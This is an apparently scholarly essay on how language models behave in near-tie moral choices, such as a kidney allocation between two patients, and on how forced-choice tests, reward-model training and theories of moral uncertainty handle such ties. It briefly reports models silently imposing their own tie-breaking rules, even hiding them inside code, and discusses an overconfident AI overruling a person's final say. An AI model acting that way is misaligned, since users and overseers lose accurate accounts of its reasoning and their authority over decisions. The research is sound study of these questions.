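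The answer format can also make a reversal look like a change of moral view when it isn't one. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, had 16 models agree or disagree with statements about 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman could rob a store to pay for surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability. The statement was either that he should rob the store or that he should not. They counted agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the robbery. By this binary measure, endorsement among the US commercial models rose from 40% to 98% when the statement changed from "should" to "should not". Across all the dilemmas, endorsement of the action in question rose from 24% to 77% in four small open-weight models.

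Someone who thinks the repairman may rob the store but doesn't have to should disagree with both statements, so a near tie could in principle produce this pattern. To check, two people coded 198 responses by the position each one took. Only one response treated the action as permissible but not required. The binary measure counted 102 responses as endorsements, but 39 of them (38%) were not. Of those 39, 25 opposed the action, eight were uncertain, five refused to judge, and one was the "permissible but not required" response.

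The sample deliberately included extra negated statements, so the 38% isn't a rate for all the models' answers. The error occurred in 0 of 9 answers to plain "should" statements and 26 of 57 answers to the most complicated negated ones. After adjusting for the extra negated statements, Elkins and Chun estimated genuine endorsement at 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not". The binary measure, averaged over the 16 models, instead rises from about 28% to about 42%. The coded sample is small, but it suggests that much of the apparent reversal came from models pairing the word "disagree" with reasons against the action. This mismatch is still a defect, since a user may read only the verdict. Noise doesn't explain the models' sensitivity to wording, which did not fall when the researchers removed the randomness from the answers in a check on seven models.

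Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, found a larger reversal when they gave 82 models a voting problem 20 times in each of two wordings. In the problem, anyone who chooses option A survives, and anyone who chooses option B dies if fewer than half of all people choose B. The first wording presented these rules from a single voter's position. The second gave the outcome of each majority, with those who chose B dying if more than half chose A, and everyone surviving if more than half chose B. Models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first wording and 68.8% of answers to the second. The letters stood for the same options in both wordings, so a fixed preference for one letter can't explain the change. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's rose only from 25% to 35%.

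Indifference is an unlikely explanation because the options differ so much in what they put at risk. Option A is always safe for the voter, while option B risks the voter's life but helps protect everyone else who chooses it. Each wording emphasizes one of these considerations, so the reversal may reflect a conflict between them. It may also be partly a failure of reasoning. The second wording only implies that people who choose A always survive, and a model that failed to infer this would overestimate A's risk. A large-improvement test could help. If B were fatal only when fewer than 5% of people chose it, a model that still avoided B under the first wording would be reacting almost entirely to the wording.

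### What choices cannot reveal

The philosopher Kangyu Wang argues that choice behaviour alone can't clearly separate incomparability from equality or uncertainty. This is part of what Wang calls the Identification Problem, which is that current AI agents can't recognise a hard choice as hard.

Many agents that pursue several objectives multiply each objective by a weight and add up the results. One total must be higher than, lower than or equal to another, so these agents can't represent two options as anything other than better, worse or equal. Other agents list every option that no rival beats on all counts, known as the Pareto-optimal options. But this list mixes hard choices with easy ones. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would both be on it, because the cake is better in one respect.

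Entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the possible answers, can't distinguish indifference from incomparability or from uncertainty about which option is better. A 50/50 split between two options gives the highest possible entropy in all three cases.

The small-improvement test partly answers Wang, because it uses choices and separates equality from incomparability when noise is low. Uncertainty is harder to separate because it can produce the same choices as either one. Suppose Brandt's cross-match is still missing. A chooser who averages over the possible results might find the patients exactly even, and an extra month would then tip the choice to Alvarez, as it would for someone indifferent. A chooser who has no idea how likely each result is might not react to the month, as if the patients were incomparable.

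If an assistant is uncertain only because it lacks a fact, supplying that fact should settle its choice. Moral uncertainty can't be tested this way. If an assistant has every fact and still doesn't react to a small improvement in one option, the options may be incomparable, or the assistant may doubt which moral view is correct. The several rankings that Chawla and colleagues found for car dilemmas are similarly ambiguous, because they could reflect error or a real conflict of values. The several rankings they found for city populations must reflect error, because there is a right answer.

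Asking a model whether two options are comparable is unreliable, even when the answer follows from logic. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. The ranking often didn't determine the answer, but all four models nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when that was its only item and the other bundle had 20. They rarely mentioned that they were making an assumption. GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake when given a partial list of comparisons, often declaring two items incomparable when the list implied which one was preferred.

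Better training data might help, but Wang doubts collecting it would be practical. Labellers would have to distinguish incomparability from both indifference and uncertainty, which takes careful conceptual work.

### An ensemble that must agree

Wang's proposed remedy is to give an agent several reward models that weight its objectives slightly differently. Each set of weights should be a permissible way to balance the objectives. If all the models score the same option highest, the agent prefers it. If they all score the options as equal, the agent is indifferent. If their rankings differ, the agent treats the choice as hard. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one.

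Suppose Alvarez has waited 6 years and would gain 10 years of life, while Brandt has waited 2 years and would gain 15. Two models each give 1 point per year of waiting, but one gives 0.6 points per year of life gained and the other gives 1 point.

| Patient | Score at 0.6 points per year of life | Score at 1 point per year of life |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | 11 | 17 |
| Alvarez | 12 | 16 |
| Alvarez with one more month of waiting | 12.1 | 16.1 |
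| Alvarez with two more years of waiting | 14 | 18 |

The two models rank the original pair differently, and they still do if Alvarez gains an extra month. If he gains two extra years, both rank him higher. If the patients were identical, both models would score them equally, and an extra month for Alvarez would make both rank him higher. The ensemble therefore gives the right result in the small-improvement test for both equality and incomparability. An agent that picked one of the two models at random for each answer would name each patient in the original pair half the time, and an observer couldn't tell why.

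Wang proposes the ensemble but has not tested it. It would probably be slower and more expensive than a single model, and it does not settle what the agent should do once it finds a hard choice, which Wang calls the Resolution Problem. Disagreement among the models also indicates a hard choice only if it comes from the weights. Reward models that learned from data might disagree because one of them learned badly, and the agent would then mistake an error for a hard choice.

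The result also depends on which weights the designers permit. In the example, the two patients tie when a year of life is worth 0.8 points, so the choice counts as hard only if the permitted range includes weights above and below that. If the designers had allowed only weights from 0.85 to 1, every model would have ranked Brandt higher, and the agent would have reported a clear preference.

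## What forced-choice tests measure and what a third option changes

Most tests of an AI's preferences use forced choices. Researchers who study surveys and shopping have long disagreed about whether forced-choice questions reveal opinions or create them, and both sides have evidence that is relevant to AI.

### Why testers force an answer

Someone who leans slightly towards Alvarez may not say so if the question offers "no opinion". She may also choose "no opinion" to avoid the effort of working out what she thinks. Survey researchers call this satisficing, which means giving an answer that is just good enough to move on.

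*The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) reports nine experiments in three household surveys from around 1990. Offering a no-opinion option reduced the number of usable answers without improving their quality. If the option mainly let people without opinions say so, the remaining answers should have been better, for instance more consistent over time.

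The option appealed most to the least educated respondents, and it appealed more late in the interview. The link with education is ambiguous, because people with less schooling may really have fewer opinions on survey topics. The greater appeal late in the interview is better evidence of satisficing, because people lose patience as an interview goes on but usually still have opinions. Survey researchers came to accept that the option mainly encourages people to save effort. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024) agrees that this can happen, particularly on certain issues, but argues that the conventional view should be reassessed.

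The argument applies only partly to AI, because a language model doesn't lose patience. But offering "unsure" as an answer could still hide a real preference. Suppose an AI names Alvarez in 90% of forced answers but picks "unsure" whenever it can. A test that always allows "unsure" will miss this strong preference, which could affect what the AI does when it has to act.

### What forcing hides

The case against forcing a choice is that it produces an answer even when the respondent has no opinion. It can also distort how often each option is chosen, because the option not to choose doesn't draw answers evenly from the others. In *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003), Dhar and Simonson showed that middling options lost more than their share of consumers' choices once people could decline to choose. Someone torn between a cheap camera and an expensive one may settle for a mid-priced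 one if she has to buy, but otherwise leave without a camera. *Rejectable Choice Sets* argues that a no-choice option can change what people choose even when they don't select it, because having it alters how they decide.

A pilot study by McElfresh and colleagues shows how large the shift can be in the kidney case. They asked 15 questions about pairs of patients who could differ in age, drinking and number of young dependents. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient, while another 62 could also answer "flip a coin". The table adds up the votes over all 15 questions, where the "favourite" is whichever patient in a pair got more votes.

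| Group | Favourite | Other patient | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 83% | 17% | not offered |
| Coin allowed | 62% | 8% | 30% |
| Coin allowed, leaving out the flips | 89% | 11% | |
| Coin allowed, splitting the flips evenly | 77% | 23% | |

If people flipped a coin only when they had no preference, splitting the flips evenly between the two options should reproduce the forced-choice result. But an even split gives the favourite a smaller share of the votes than the forced choice did, and leaving the flips out gives it a larger one. McElfresh and colleagues found both differences statistically significant, but their test probably overstates the certainty because it pooled all the votes even though each person cast 15.

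The figures also allow a rough estimate of how the coin-flippers would have chosen if forced to name a patient. If the two groups were alike, and if everyone who named a patient would have named the same one when forced, then about 71% of the coin-flippers would have chosen the favourite. A forced question would therefore have shown that they leaned towards the favourite on average, but not that they preferred not to act on that lean when a life depended on it.

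McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. People who must choose which patient gets a kidney overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most people who are allowed to flip a coin do so. An AI that learned from the forced answers would learn to rank patients by a single weekly drink, even though most of the people who gave those answers would apparently reject deciding that way. The example also complicates the small-improvement test, because one drink fewer settles the choice when people are forced to choose but usually doesn't when they can flip a coin. A tester who runs only the forced version could therefore mistake a reluctant choice for a clear preference.

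A coin flip also doesn't always mean that the options are close. In a larger study, 132 people each answered 40 questions with the coin available, and 26 of them never used it. For each of the other 106, the researchers looked for the rule that best predicted when that person would flip. The best rule was "flip when the patients are about equally good" for 29 people and "flip when both patients are attractive candidates" for 22. For another 30, the best predictor was a small neural network, which doesn't explain why they flipped. No single reason for flipping fitted everyone, though the counts are rough because each rule was fitted to only 20 answers per person.

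### What language models do with a coin

Dickerson and colleagues gave 14 of these kidney questions to nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now well behind the best models. The two patients differed in one respect in nine of the questions, and in two or three respects in the other five. Each model answered the full set 60 times.

With no coin on offer, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority choice for that pair. For the eight models with reported figures, between 0.2% and 6.2% of answers went against the model's own usual choice. These figures compare disagreement among many people with variation within a single model, so they don't show that any one person wavered more than a model did. The models' consistency doesn't show that they had firm views either, because when the researchers described Patient B before Patient A, Claude 3.5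 Haiku changed its preferred patient in 36% of the pairs and GPT-4o in 7%.

The researchers then added a third answer, "Flip a coin", between the two patients. People chose it fairly evenly across the pairs, but the models hardly used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than any other model, though still much less often than people did.

A model might avoid the coin for reasons unrelated to how close the choice is, such as treating a lottery as the wrong way to allocate a kidney. Dickerson and colleagues replaced the coin with four other answers in turn: "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The models rarely chose any of these, though the wording changed the results somewhat for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

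This is good evidence that the models differed from people, but weaker evidence that they overlooked near ties, because many of the pairs weren't near ties by ordinary standards. If two patients differ only in age, one 18 and the other 55, a model can reasonably treat age as decisive, and "too similar" would be a strange answer. People flipped on such pairs too, perhaps because they didn't think age should decide.

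The low rates also depended somewhat on the set-up. Each model could see its earlier answers, which may have encouraged it to keep naming patients. When the researchers hid those answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro flipped every time on two pairs that differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B each did so on one. With randomness set very high, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 flipped almost always, but they also produced a lot of gibberish, so the flips probably didn't reflect hesitation.

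Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open-weight models on the first 30 of 40 answers from each of 132 people, then tested them on the last 10. None of the models chose to flip a coin before training, but they did so often afterwards. The best of them, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 66% of people's answers, up from 45% before training. A simple decision tree trained on the same data predicted 64%.

But more than 60% of the models' flips came on questions where the person had named a patient, and the models did not flip on more than 75% of the questions where the person had. If people flipped about 30% of the time, as in the pilot, a model that flipped at random would be wrong on about 70% of its flips. The trained models may therefore have learned how often people flip without learning much about which questions they flip on.

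Part of this failure was unavoidable, because the models were given information only about the patients, not about the person answering, and some people flip often while others never do. Individual habits matter a good deal. A decision tree fitted to one person's first 20 answers predicted 71% of that person's other answers on average. Language models given the same 20 answers as examples in the prompt predicted only 43% to 54%.

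### When "not enough information" is the correct answer

Moral questions have no agreed set of correct answers, so nobody can say exactly when a model should have used the third option. Hosseini and colleagues avoided this problem by asking questions about preferences where logic determines whether there is an answer. If a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, it follows that she prefers tea to juice, but those preferences don't determine whether she would rather have the tea alone or the coffee and the juice together.

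GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight OSS-120B all did much worse on questions without a determined answer than on matching questions with one. Of the undetermined questions, they did best on those where an item was missing from the list, which is easy to notice, and worst on comparisons such as the one between the drinks, where nothing is visibly missing and the model has to work out that no answer follows.

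The models filled the gap with their own tie-breaking rules rather than reporting it. One was the rule already described, which favours the bundle with the best single item. On partial lists of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes decided by counting how many comparisons each item won. Counting an answer as correct whenever the model named its assumption barely changed the difference in scores between the two kinds of question.

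Models that could run programs were always wrong on bundle comparisons and rankings without a determined answer, because they wrote their own tie-breaking rule into the program. This made the tie-breaking harder to spot, since a user who saw only the output could not have known that the model's own rule had decided the result.

Hosseini and colleagues then tried making it easier to report that no answer follows, either by adding "if known" to the question or by offering a list of answers that included "there is not enough information to decide". Both helped on some tasks, and the list of answers helped most. On partial lists of comparisons, though, the extra answer made Gemini 2.5 Pro better at recognising when the comparisons left the answer open, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to choose "not enough information" even when the comparisons settled the answer.

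How often a model declines depends partly on the format of the test, so a rate measured in one test is a poor guide to the rate in a different one. In another set of tasks, models had to match people with each other or with objects under strict conditions that were sometimes impossible to satisfy. When the models had to construct a solution and could report that none existed, they caught more of the impossible cases but also gave up on more of the solvable ones. When the same models only had to pick a solution from a list that included "none of the above", none of them picked that answer wrongly, but all of them picked it too rarely when it was right.

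### Forced comparisons in training data

Developers use forced choice to train AI systems as well as to measure them. To train a chat model, they commonly show people, called annotators, two answers and ask which is better. They then train a reward model to predict these choices and use it to train the chat model. Annotators usually have to pick one of the two answers, so they can't report finding the two incomparable.

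*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that forced choice makes a reasonable person look irrational. If she must choose between options she can't rank, she may choose at random, and so choose differently when the same pair comes up again. A system that learns her preferences on the assumption that she has a complete ranking will treat the change as an error.

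Reversals on one pair could still mean that the two options are exactly tied, which is compatible with a complete ranking. Comparing three options can rule this out. Suppose an annotator finds Alvarez and Brandt incomparable, and the data also include an improved Alvarez who has waited a month longer. She always picks the improved Alvarez over the original, but she picks either version over Brandt only half the time. No set of scores can reproduce this, because if both versions were exactly tied with Brandt, they would also be tied with each other.

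A reward model that gives each option one score cannot match how often the annotator chooses each option in all three comparisons. If she makes each comparison equally often, the best logistic fit predicts that she will choose the improved Alvarez over the original 82% of the time, the improved Alvarez over Brandt 68% of the time, and Brandt over the original Alvarez 68% of the time. She has neither of the preferences involving Brandt that the model predicts. The model also predicts that she will choose the original Alvarez over the improved one 18% of the time, although she never does.

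This matters for whether an AI leaves decisions to people. Benavoli and colleagues analyse a game in which an AI learns a person's preferences from her choices and may either act or let her have the final say. They prove that the AI will always defer to her if she is fully rational. If she makes mistakes, it can be relied on to defer only if it explicitly represents its own uncertainty about her preferences. Forced comparisons can make a careful person seem to be making mistakes, which gives an overconfident AI a bad reason to overrule her.

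The obvious remedy, letting annotators answer "neither is better", helps only if the learner treats that answer correctly. A learner that records it as an exact tie will still predict that the improved Alvarez beats Brandt. Annotators paid by the task might also use the option to save effort, as Krosnick and colleagues would predict. And the kidney experiment suggests that a model trained on such answers can learn to decline without learning when to decline. Developers who add the option should therefore probably repeat some pairs and include a few with an obvious winner, to check how each annotator uses it.

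### Reporting three scores

The same checks are useful for testing an AI. MoralChoice (2023), by Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, is an early step towards them. It separates 687 clear scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, from 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. A tester needs both kinds, because a third option is informative only if the AI uses it more when the choice is closer.

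A test of the kidney question could run as follows.

1. Write two versions of the case. In the near tie, Alvarez has waited six years and Brandt two, but Brandt would gain more years of life. In the clear case, Alvarez has waited longer and would also gain more.
2. Ask for one name, 100 times with Alvarez listed first and 100 times with Brandt first. Start a new conversation each time, so that the AI can't see its earlier answers.
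3. Ask again with the extra answer "Neither patient has the stronger claim", and vary its place in the list.
4. Run another round with "I need more information" as the extra answer, because a request for a missing fact calls for a different response from a report of a tie.

The preference score is the share of forced answers in the near tie that name Alvarez, averaged over the two orders. The stability score is 100 minus the difference, in percentage points, between the shares in the two orders. The third score is how often the AI uses the extra answer in the near tie, reported next to the same rate for the clear case.

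The table gives invented results for two models.

| Measure | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Names Alvarez when Alvarez is first | 60% | 100% |
| Names Alvarez when Brandt is first | 60% | 20% |
| Preference | 60% | 60% |
| Stability | 100 | 20 |
| Says neither has the stronger claim, near tie | 70% | 2% |
| Says neither has the stronger claim, clear case | 3% | 2% |

A standard forced-choice test would show both models favouring Alvarez by 60 to 40. A single name from Model X means little, but the order of the list doesn't affect its choice, and it will usually report the close call if the format allows. The hospital could therefore solve much of the problem by changing the form. That would do almost nothing for Model Y, which follows the order of the list and hardly ever uses the extra answer. If another model answered "neither" 70% of the time in both cases, its 70% in the near tie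 would reflect a general habit rather than how close the patients were. A single combined score would hide these differences and might reward a model for declining more often in every case.

With 100 answers in each order, Model X's preference score could easily be off by 7 points and its stability score by 14, so a stability score of 90 would not be evidence of bias. A model that is stable when the order changes may still be unstable under other changes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva flipped many verdicts just by moving the instructions, so a thorough tester would also vary where the instructions appear and report the lowest stability found. Someone should also read a sample of the full answers, because Elkins and Chun found that a bare count of "agree" and "disagree" can give a wrong picture of a model's position.

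None of the three scores separates indifference from incomparability, so the tester should also run the small-improvement test with the extra answer available. If Model X still picks "neither" about 70% of the time when Alvarez has waited another month, it may be treating the patients as incomparable. Or it may be treating the extra month as too small a difference to decide who gets a kidney, as most people did with the extra weekly drink.

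## What theories of moral uncertainty recommend in a near tie

Philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing under moral uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which moral view is correct. The rules aren't meant for cases where options are incomparable within a single view.

In the kidney case, the doubt is between a waiting-time view, which favours Alvarez, and a benefit view, which favours Brandt. Suppose the assistant has a credence, or degree of belief, of 50% in each view. Suppose also that naming the right patient is worth 10 points on each view and naming the other is worth 0. (All the points in the kidney examples are invented.)

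### Three rules for one tie

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend the rule "maximise expected choiceworthiness". An option's choiceworthiness on a moral view is the strength of the reasons that view gives for choosing it. The rule averages these values across views, weighting each by the chooser's credence in it:

Expected choiceworthiness = (credence in view 1 × value on view 1) + (credence in view 2 × value on view 2) + …

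Alvarez scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Brandt scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. The rule therefore permits either choice.

The main argument for averaging is that it is already the standard way to handle doubt about facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord imagine someone who is certain that she shouldn't eat an animal if it is a person, but doesn't know whether chickens are persons. She also can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before she could decide whether to eat chicken, which suggests that both kinds of doubt should be handled the same way.

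A simpler rule is to follow the most probable view. Gustafsson and Torpman's *In defence of my favourite theory* (2014) argues that this gives consistent choices over time and avoids comparing values across views. When two views are each at 50%, though, there is no single favourite. Their full rule, as MacAskill and colleagues set it out, lets the chooser follow any joint favourite that she has not violated more recently than the others. The assistant may therefore name either patient the first time. If it names Alvarez, it violates the benefit view, so it must follow the waiting-time view in the next such case. An assistant that starts every conversation afresh can't obey this rule, because it doesn't remember which view it violated last.

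Under this rule, a tie can also disappear merely because one view is divided into versions. Suppose the assistant notices that the benefit view has two versions, one that counts years of life and one that adjusts them for quality, and gives each a credence of 25%. Both versions favour Brandt, but the waiting-time view is now the single favourite, so Alvarez gets the kidney. Gustafsson and Torpman count two versions as one view only if the chooser is certain never to face a case in which they disagree. That doesn't restore the tie here, because the two versions will disagree about some patients. MacAskill and colleagues add that, by this definition, any real chooser would have only a tiny credence even in her favourite view.

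The third rule treats the choice as a negotiation. Bostrom (2009) sketched a parliament of moral views as a metaphor, and Newberry and Ord (2021) developed the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each view gets imaginary delegates in proportion to the chooser's credence in it, so here each side has 50. The delegates can trade votes across decisions and propose new options. They then vote, believing that a lottery will decide and that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This gives even a majority a reason to compromise, since it might lose the draw. In fact the option with the most votes wins, so an option with little support can't win by luck. If the kidney is the only decision and Alvarez and Brandt are the only options, the delegates have nothing to trade and the vote is 50–50.

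### What it is worth to find out

All three rules would give the same results if naming the right patient were worth only 0.1 points on each view. That might be so if Alvarez had waited one week longer than Brandt, and Brandt stood to gain one more week of life. Naming the wrong patient would then be a trivial mistake on either view, whereas in the original case it would be a serious one. The original case is a tie only because the two views disagree equally strongly in opposite directions. A tester who saw only the assistant's answers could not tell these cases apart, since both might produce an even split.

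The two ties differ in how much the assistant would gain by learning which view is right. In the high-stakes tie, choosing now gives 5 points on average. If the assistant first learned which view was right, it would name the patient that view favors and get 10 points either way, so the expected gain is 10 − 5 = 5 points. In the low-stakes tie, the expected gain is 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 points.

| | Low-stakes tie | High-stakes tie |
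|---|---|---|
| Value of naming the right patient | 0.1 | 10 |
| Expected value of choosing now | 0.05 | 5 |
| Expected value after learning which view is right | 0.1 | 10 |
| Gain from learning | 0.05 | 5 |
| Gain from advice that is right 75% of the time | 0.025 | 2.5 |

Delay or consultation is worthwhile only if the expected loss from it is smaller than this gain. In the kidney case, the main risk is that neither patient gets the organ. Suppose that, on both views, a transplant for either patient is worth 100 points on top of the points for naming the right one. In the high-stakes tie, choosing now is worth 105 points and choosing correctly later is worth 110, so the assistant should wait if the chance of losing the kidney is below 5/110, or about 4.5%. In the low-stakes tie, the limit is about 0.05%. Almost any delay would be too risky there, so the assistant should choose now.

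Expected values can tie even when credences are unequal. If the assistant had 10% credence in the waiting-time view and 90% in the benefit view, but the first put 90 points at stake and the second put 10, both patients would score 9. When two views disagree about which of two options is better, the assistant can also calculate the expected gain from learning which view is right. For each view, it multiplies its credence in that view by the points it would lose by choosing against the view if the view were right. The smaller product is the expected gain. In a tie the two products are equal, so the gain here is 9 points.

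The gain from learning which moral view is right can be large even when the choice is not close. MacAskill and colleagues describe a foundation that must give $10 million either to malaria prevention or to a campaign for cage-free hens. Its leader thinks the malaria grant would provide 100,000 years of healthy human life. She has 1% credence in a view on which the hen campaign is worth 3.8 million such years, and otherwise thinks it worthless. The malaria grant therefore has a much higher expected value, 100,000 years compared with 38,000. But if she learned that the view favoring the hen campaign was true, she could switch grants and gain 3.7 million years. At a 1% chance, finding out is worth 37,000 years in expectation, or $3.7 million at the malaria grant's cost of $100 per year.

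### Why advice is worth less than certainty

Those figures assume that the chooser learns the answer for certain, so they set an upper limit on the value of advice. An adviser who is right 75% of the time raises the expected value of the high-stakes tie from 5 to 7.5, which is half the increase that certainty would bring, and one who is right half the time adds nothing.

Any advice that is better than chance has some value at an exact tie between equally probable views with equal stakes, but away from the tie it has to be accurate enough to change the decision. If the assistant had 60% credence in the waiting-time view and naming the right patient was worth 10 points on each view, it would name Alvarez and expect 6 points. An adviser who was right 60% of the time would be useless, because the assistant would do just as well without her. In the foundation example, philosophical research that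 is right 90% of the time is worth about $2.3 million. Its value falls to about $300,000 at 75% and to zero at 70%.

An assistant is unlikely to discover the correct moral view in the time a donated kidney can be kept in cold storage. It can quickly get someone's opinion, but the calculation is only as good as the estimate of how often that person is right.

There may be a reason to consult people that doesn't depend on what they know. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) point out that if developers knew what was right, they could justify an AI's rules by showing that the rules were correct. Moral uncertainty removes that justification, and giving affected people a say might supply a political one instead. They do not think this is settled. It depends partly on whether an AI's rules can really coerce its users and whether a democratic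 procedure would make the coercion legitimate. Their argument is about an AI's general rules, so it supports asking patients and the public how to weigh waiting time against benefit more than it supports calling a committee about Alvarez.

### A third option

Sometimes the best response to a high-stakes tie is a third option. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. Susan finds two views equally likely, that a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's and that it doesn't count at all. The table shows the value of each option on each view.

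| Option | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing | Chimpanzee welfare counts fully | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |

The two extreme options tie at 50, and splitting the drug beats both by a wide margin. Splitting is slightly wrong on both views, but it avoids the risk of a serious wrong.

The third option also makes it much less urgent to find out which view is right. If Susan could not split the drug, learning the truth would raise her expected score from 50 to 75. Because she can split it, learning the truth would raise her score only from 73.5 to 75. If finding out lowered her score by 5 points, it would be worthwhile only if she could not split the drug. An assistant in a high-stakes tie should therefore look for a compromise before it delays or asks.

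A kidney can't be split, but a third patient may offer a compromise. Suppose Carter has waited almost as long as Alvarez and would gain almost as much as Brandt, so that naming Carter is worth 9 points on each view. Carter's expected choiceworthiness is then 9, against 5 for either of the others. The parliament would choose Carter too, because each side expects only 5 points from the lottery. Someone who follows her favourite theory would never choose Carter, since on each view another patient is better.

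Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament is better than averaging at finding compromises. The two rules can give different results when the stakes are unequal. Suppose the waiting-time view gives Alvarez, its first choice, 10 points and Carter 9, while the benefit view gives its own first choice 1 point, Carter 0.9 and Alvarez 0. Alvarez has the highest average, 5 to Carter's 4.95. In the parliament, the delegates for both views would still prefer Carter, who gives each side 90% of what it wants, to an even chance of getting everything or nothing.

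The parliament's advantage has limits, though. If Carter were worth only 4 points on each view in the original tie, delegates who cared only about expected points would refuse the compromise and leave the choice to the lottery. Only delegates who disliked gambling would accept the compromise.

### Objections to moral hedging

Carter's narrow loss depends on the assumption that a point is worth the same on both views. Critics of averaging doubt that such comparisons make sense. If the points on the benefit view were doubled in the original tie, Brandt would win by 10 to 5, even though the patients and the assistant's credences would be the same.

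There is often more than one natural way to set the scale for comparing two moral views. Suppose ordinary morality treats killing as 1,000 times as bad as letting someone die, and a rival view treats the two as equally bad. The rival view could mean that letting someone die is far worse than most people think, or that killing is far less bad. The stakes differ by a factor of 1,000 between the two readings. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the readings are different moral views, and that a chooser can divide her credence between them. They argue that comparisons between views are often meaningful, and offer other methods for cases where they are not. For views that measure how much better one option is than another, they recommend variance voting, which rescales each view's values to have the same statistical spread. For views that only rank options, they use the Borda rule, which gives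 each option points based on its place in the ranking.

If the assistant rescaled the values separately for each choice between two patients, a gap of 0.1 and a gap of 10 would come out the same size, and it could no longer tell which ties were worth a delay. To keep that information, it has to measure the spread of each view's values over many decisions.

Another objection is that a view with extreme stakes can decide the result even when it has little credence. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does someone mild harm. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which the lie is clearly right, and 1% in an absolutist view on which lying is infinitely wrong. The infinite value outweighs everything else, so lying comes out worse on average. They reply that doubt about facts raises the same problem, such as when there is a tiny chance of an infinitely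 good heaven, and that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution there either. They also suggest treating absolutism as only a ranking of options, which would stop it from outweighing other views in this way.

Large finite stakes also cause a problem. If an assistant had 1% credence in a view with 990 points at stake and 99% in a view with 10, the options would tie at 9.9 expected points each. Learning which view was right would also appear to be worth 9.9 points, nearly twice as much as in the high-stakes kidney case. An assistant relying on this calculation could keep interrupting people to ask about a view it considered almost certainly false.

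The parliament avoids this because each view's number of delegates depends only on its credence. But as Newberry and Ord acknowledge, the parliament's choices can be circular. With three equally probable views, two-thirds of the delegates might prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. An assistant that followed this rule exactly could therefore make circular choices that a tester would mistake for noise.

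A more basic objection is that moral uncertainty makes no difference to what anyone ought to do. If the waiting-time view is correct, the kidney ought to go to Alvarez, however unsure the assistant is. MacAskill and colleagues attribute versions of this objection to the philosophers Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman. Weatherson argues that a good person cares about things like other people's needs rather than about "doing right" in the abstract, and hedging between moral views seems to require that abstract concern. Harman argues that a false moral belief does not excuse a wrong act, because someone who believes that a wrong act is required fails to care enough about what makes it wrong.

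MacAskill and colleagues reply that "ought" has more than one sense. Susan knows that splitting the drug is not the best option on either view, yet giving all of it to one patient would be reckless. They also imagine that Susan could pay $5 for a letter from her future self explaining what she will conclude about chimpanzees after long reflection. Paying seems sensible. But on either view, paying and then doing the right thing is slightly worse than just doing the right thing, so a theory on which only the correct moral view matters can't explain why she should pay. They answer Weatherson that a person can care about both people's needs and acting rightly. They answer Harman that Susan, unlike someone who never looked, has done her best to find the answer.

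The reply is partly persuasive for the design of an AI system, because a system can't follow the instruction "Do whatever is actually right" when it doesn't know what is right. Harman's point still counts against careless designers, because averaging over badly chosen credences would make a bad choice look cautious.

### Agents that apply the rules

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) describes an early attempt to build such a system. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, in simple grid versions of the trolley problem. In these, a runaway trolley is heading for a group of people, and the agent can let it continue or divert it towards someone else. The agent had fixed credences in a utilitarian view, which counted all harm, and a deontological view, which counted only harm that the agent caused.

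Averaging was easy to implement by setting the reward to the credence-weighted sum of the two views' values. Because Ecoffet and Lehman doubted that the views shared a scale, they also tried two voting methods. In Nash voting, each view had a budget of votes and was trained to use them strategically. In a single trolley problem, the view with more credence always won, however many people were on the track, so a credence of 51% had the same effect as 99%, and a tiny change across 50% reversed the decision. The method became somewhat sensitive to stakes when the agent faced two problems in a row and had to save votes for the second.

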